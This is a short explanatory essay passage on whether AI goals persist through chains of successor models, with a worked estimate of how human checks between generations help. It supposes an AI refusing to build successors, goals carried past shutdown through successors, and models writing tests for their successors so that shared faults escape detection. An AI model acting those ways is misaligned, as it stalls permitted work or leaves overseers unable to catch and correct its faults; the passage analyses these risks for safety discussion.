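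An AI trying to preserve its goals would not necessarily try to preserve itself. An AI that wanted to cure diseases might willingly let people shut it down once it had built a better successor with the same aim. If AIs planned ahead in this way, a goal could persist through a series of them even if none cared about its own survival. Selection would then not necessarily favor AIs that try to survive, even in the long run.

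But the AI would face its own alignment problem. If it didn't understand how training produces goals, its successor might end up with different goals, and a cautious AI might refuse to build one. Anthropic raises the possibility that sufficiently wise models would halt development. It also warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

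Checks between generations could slow this down. If 5% of handovers lose the intended goal and people catch and repair four-fifths of those losses, the goal has about a 64% chance of lasting through 44 generations, compared with 10% without checks. That assumes people can recognise the loss. People decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after tests exposed its faults. If the models being replaced also wrote the tests for their successors, a fault shared by both could go undetected in every generation.
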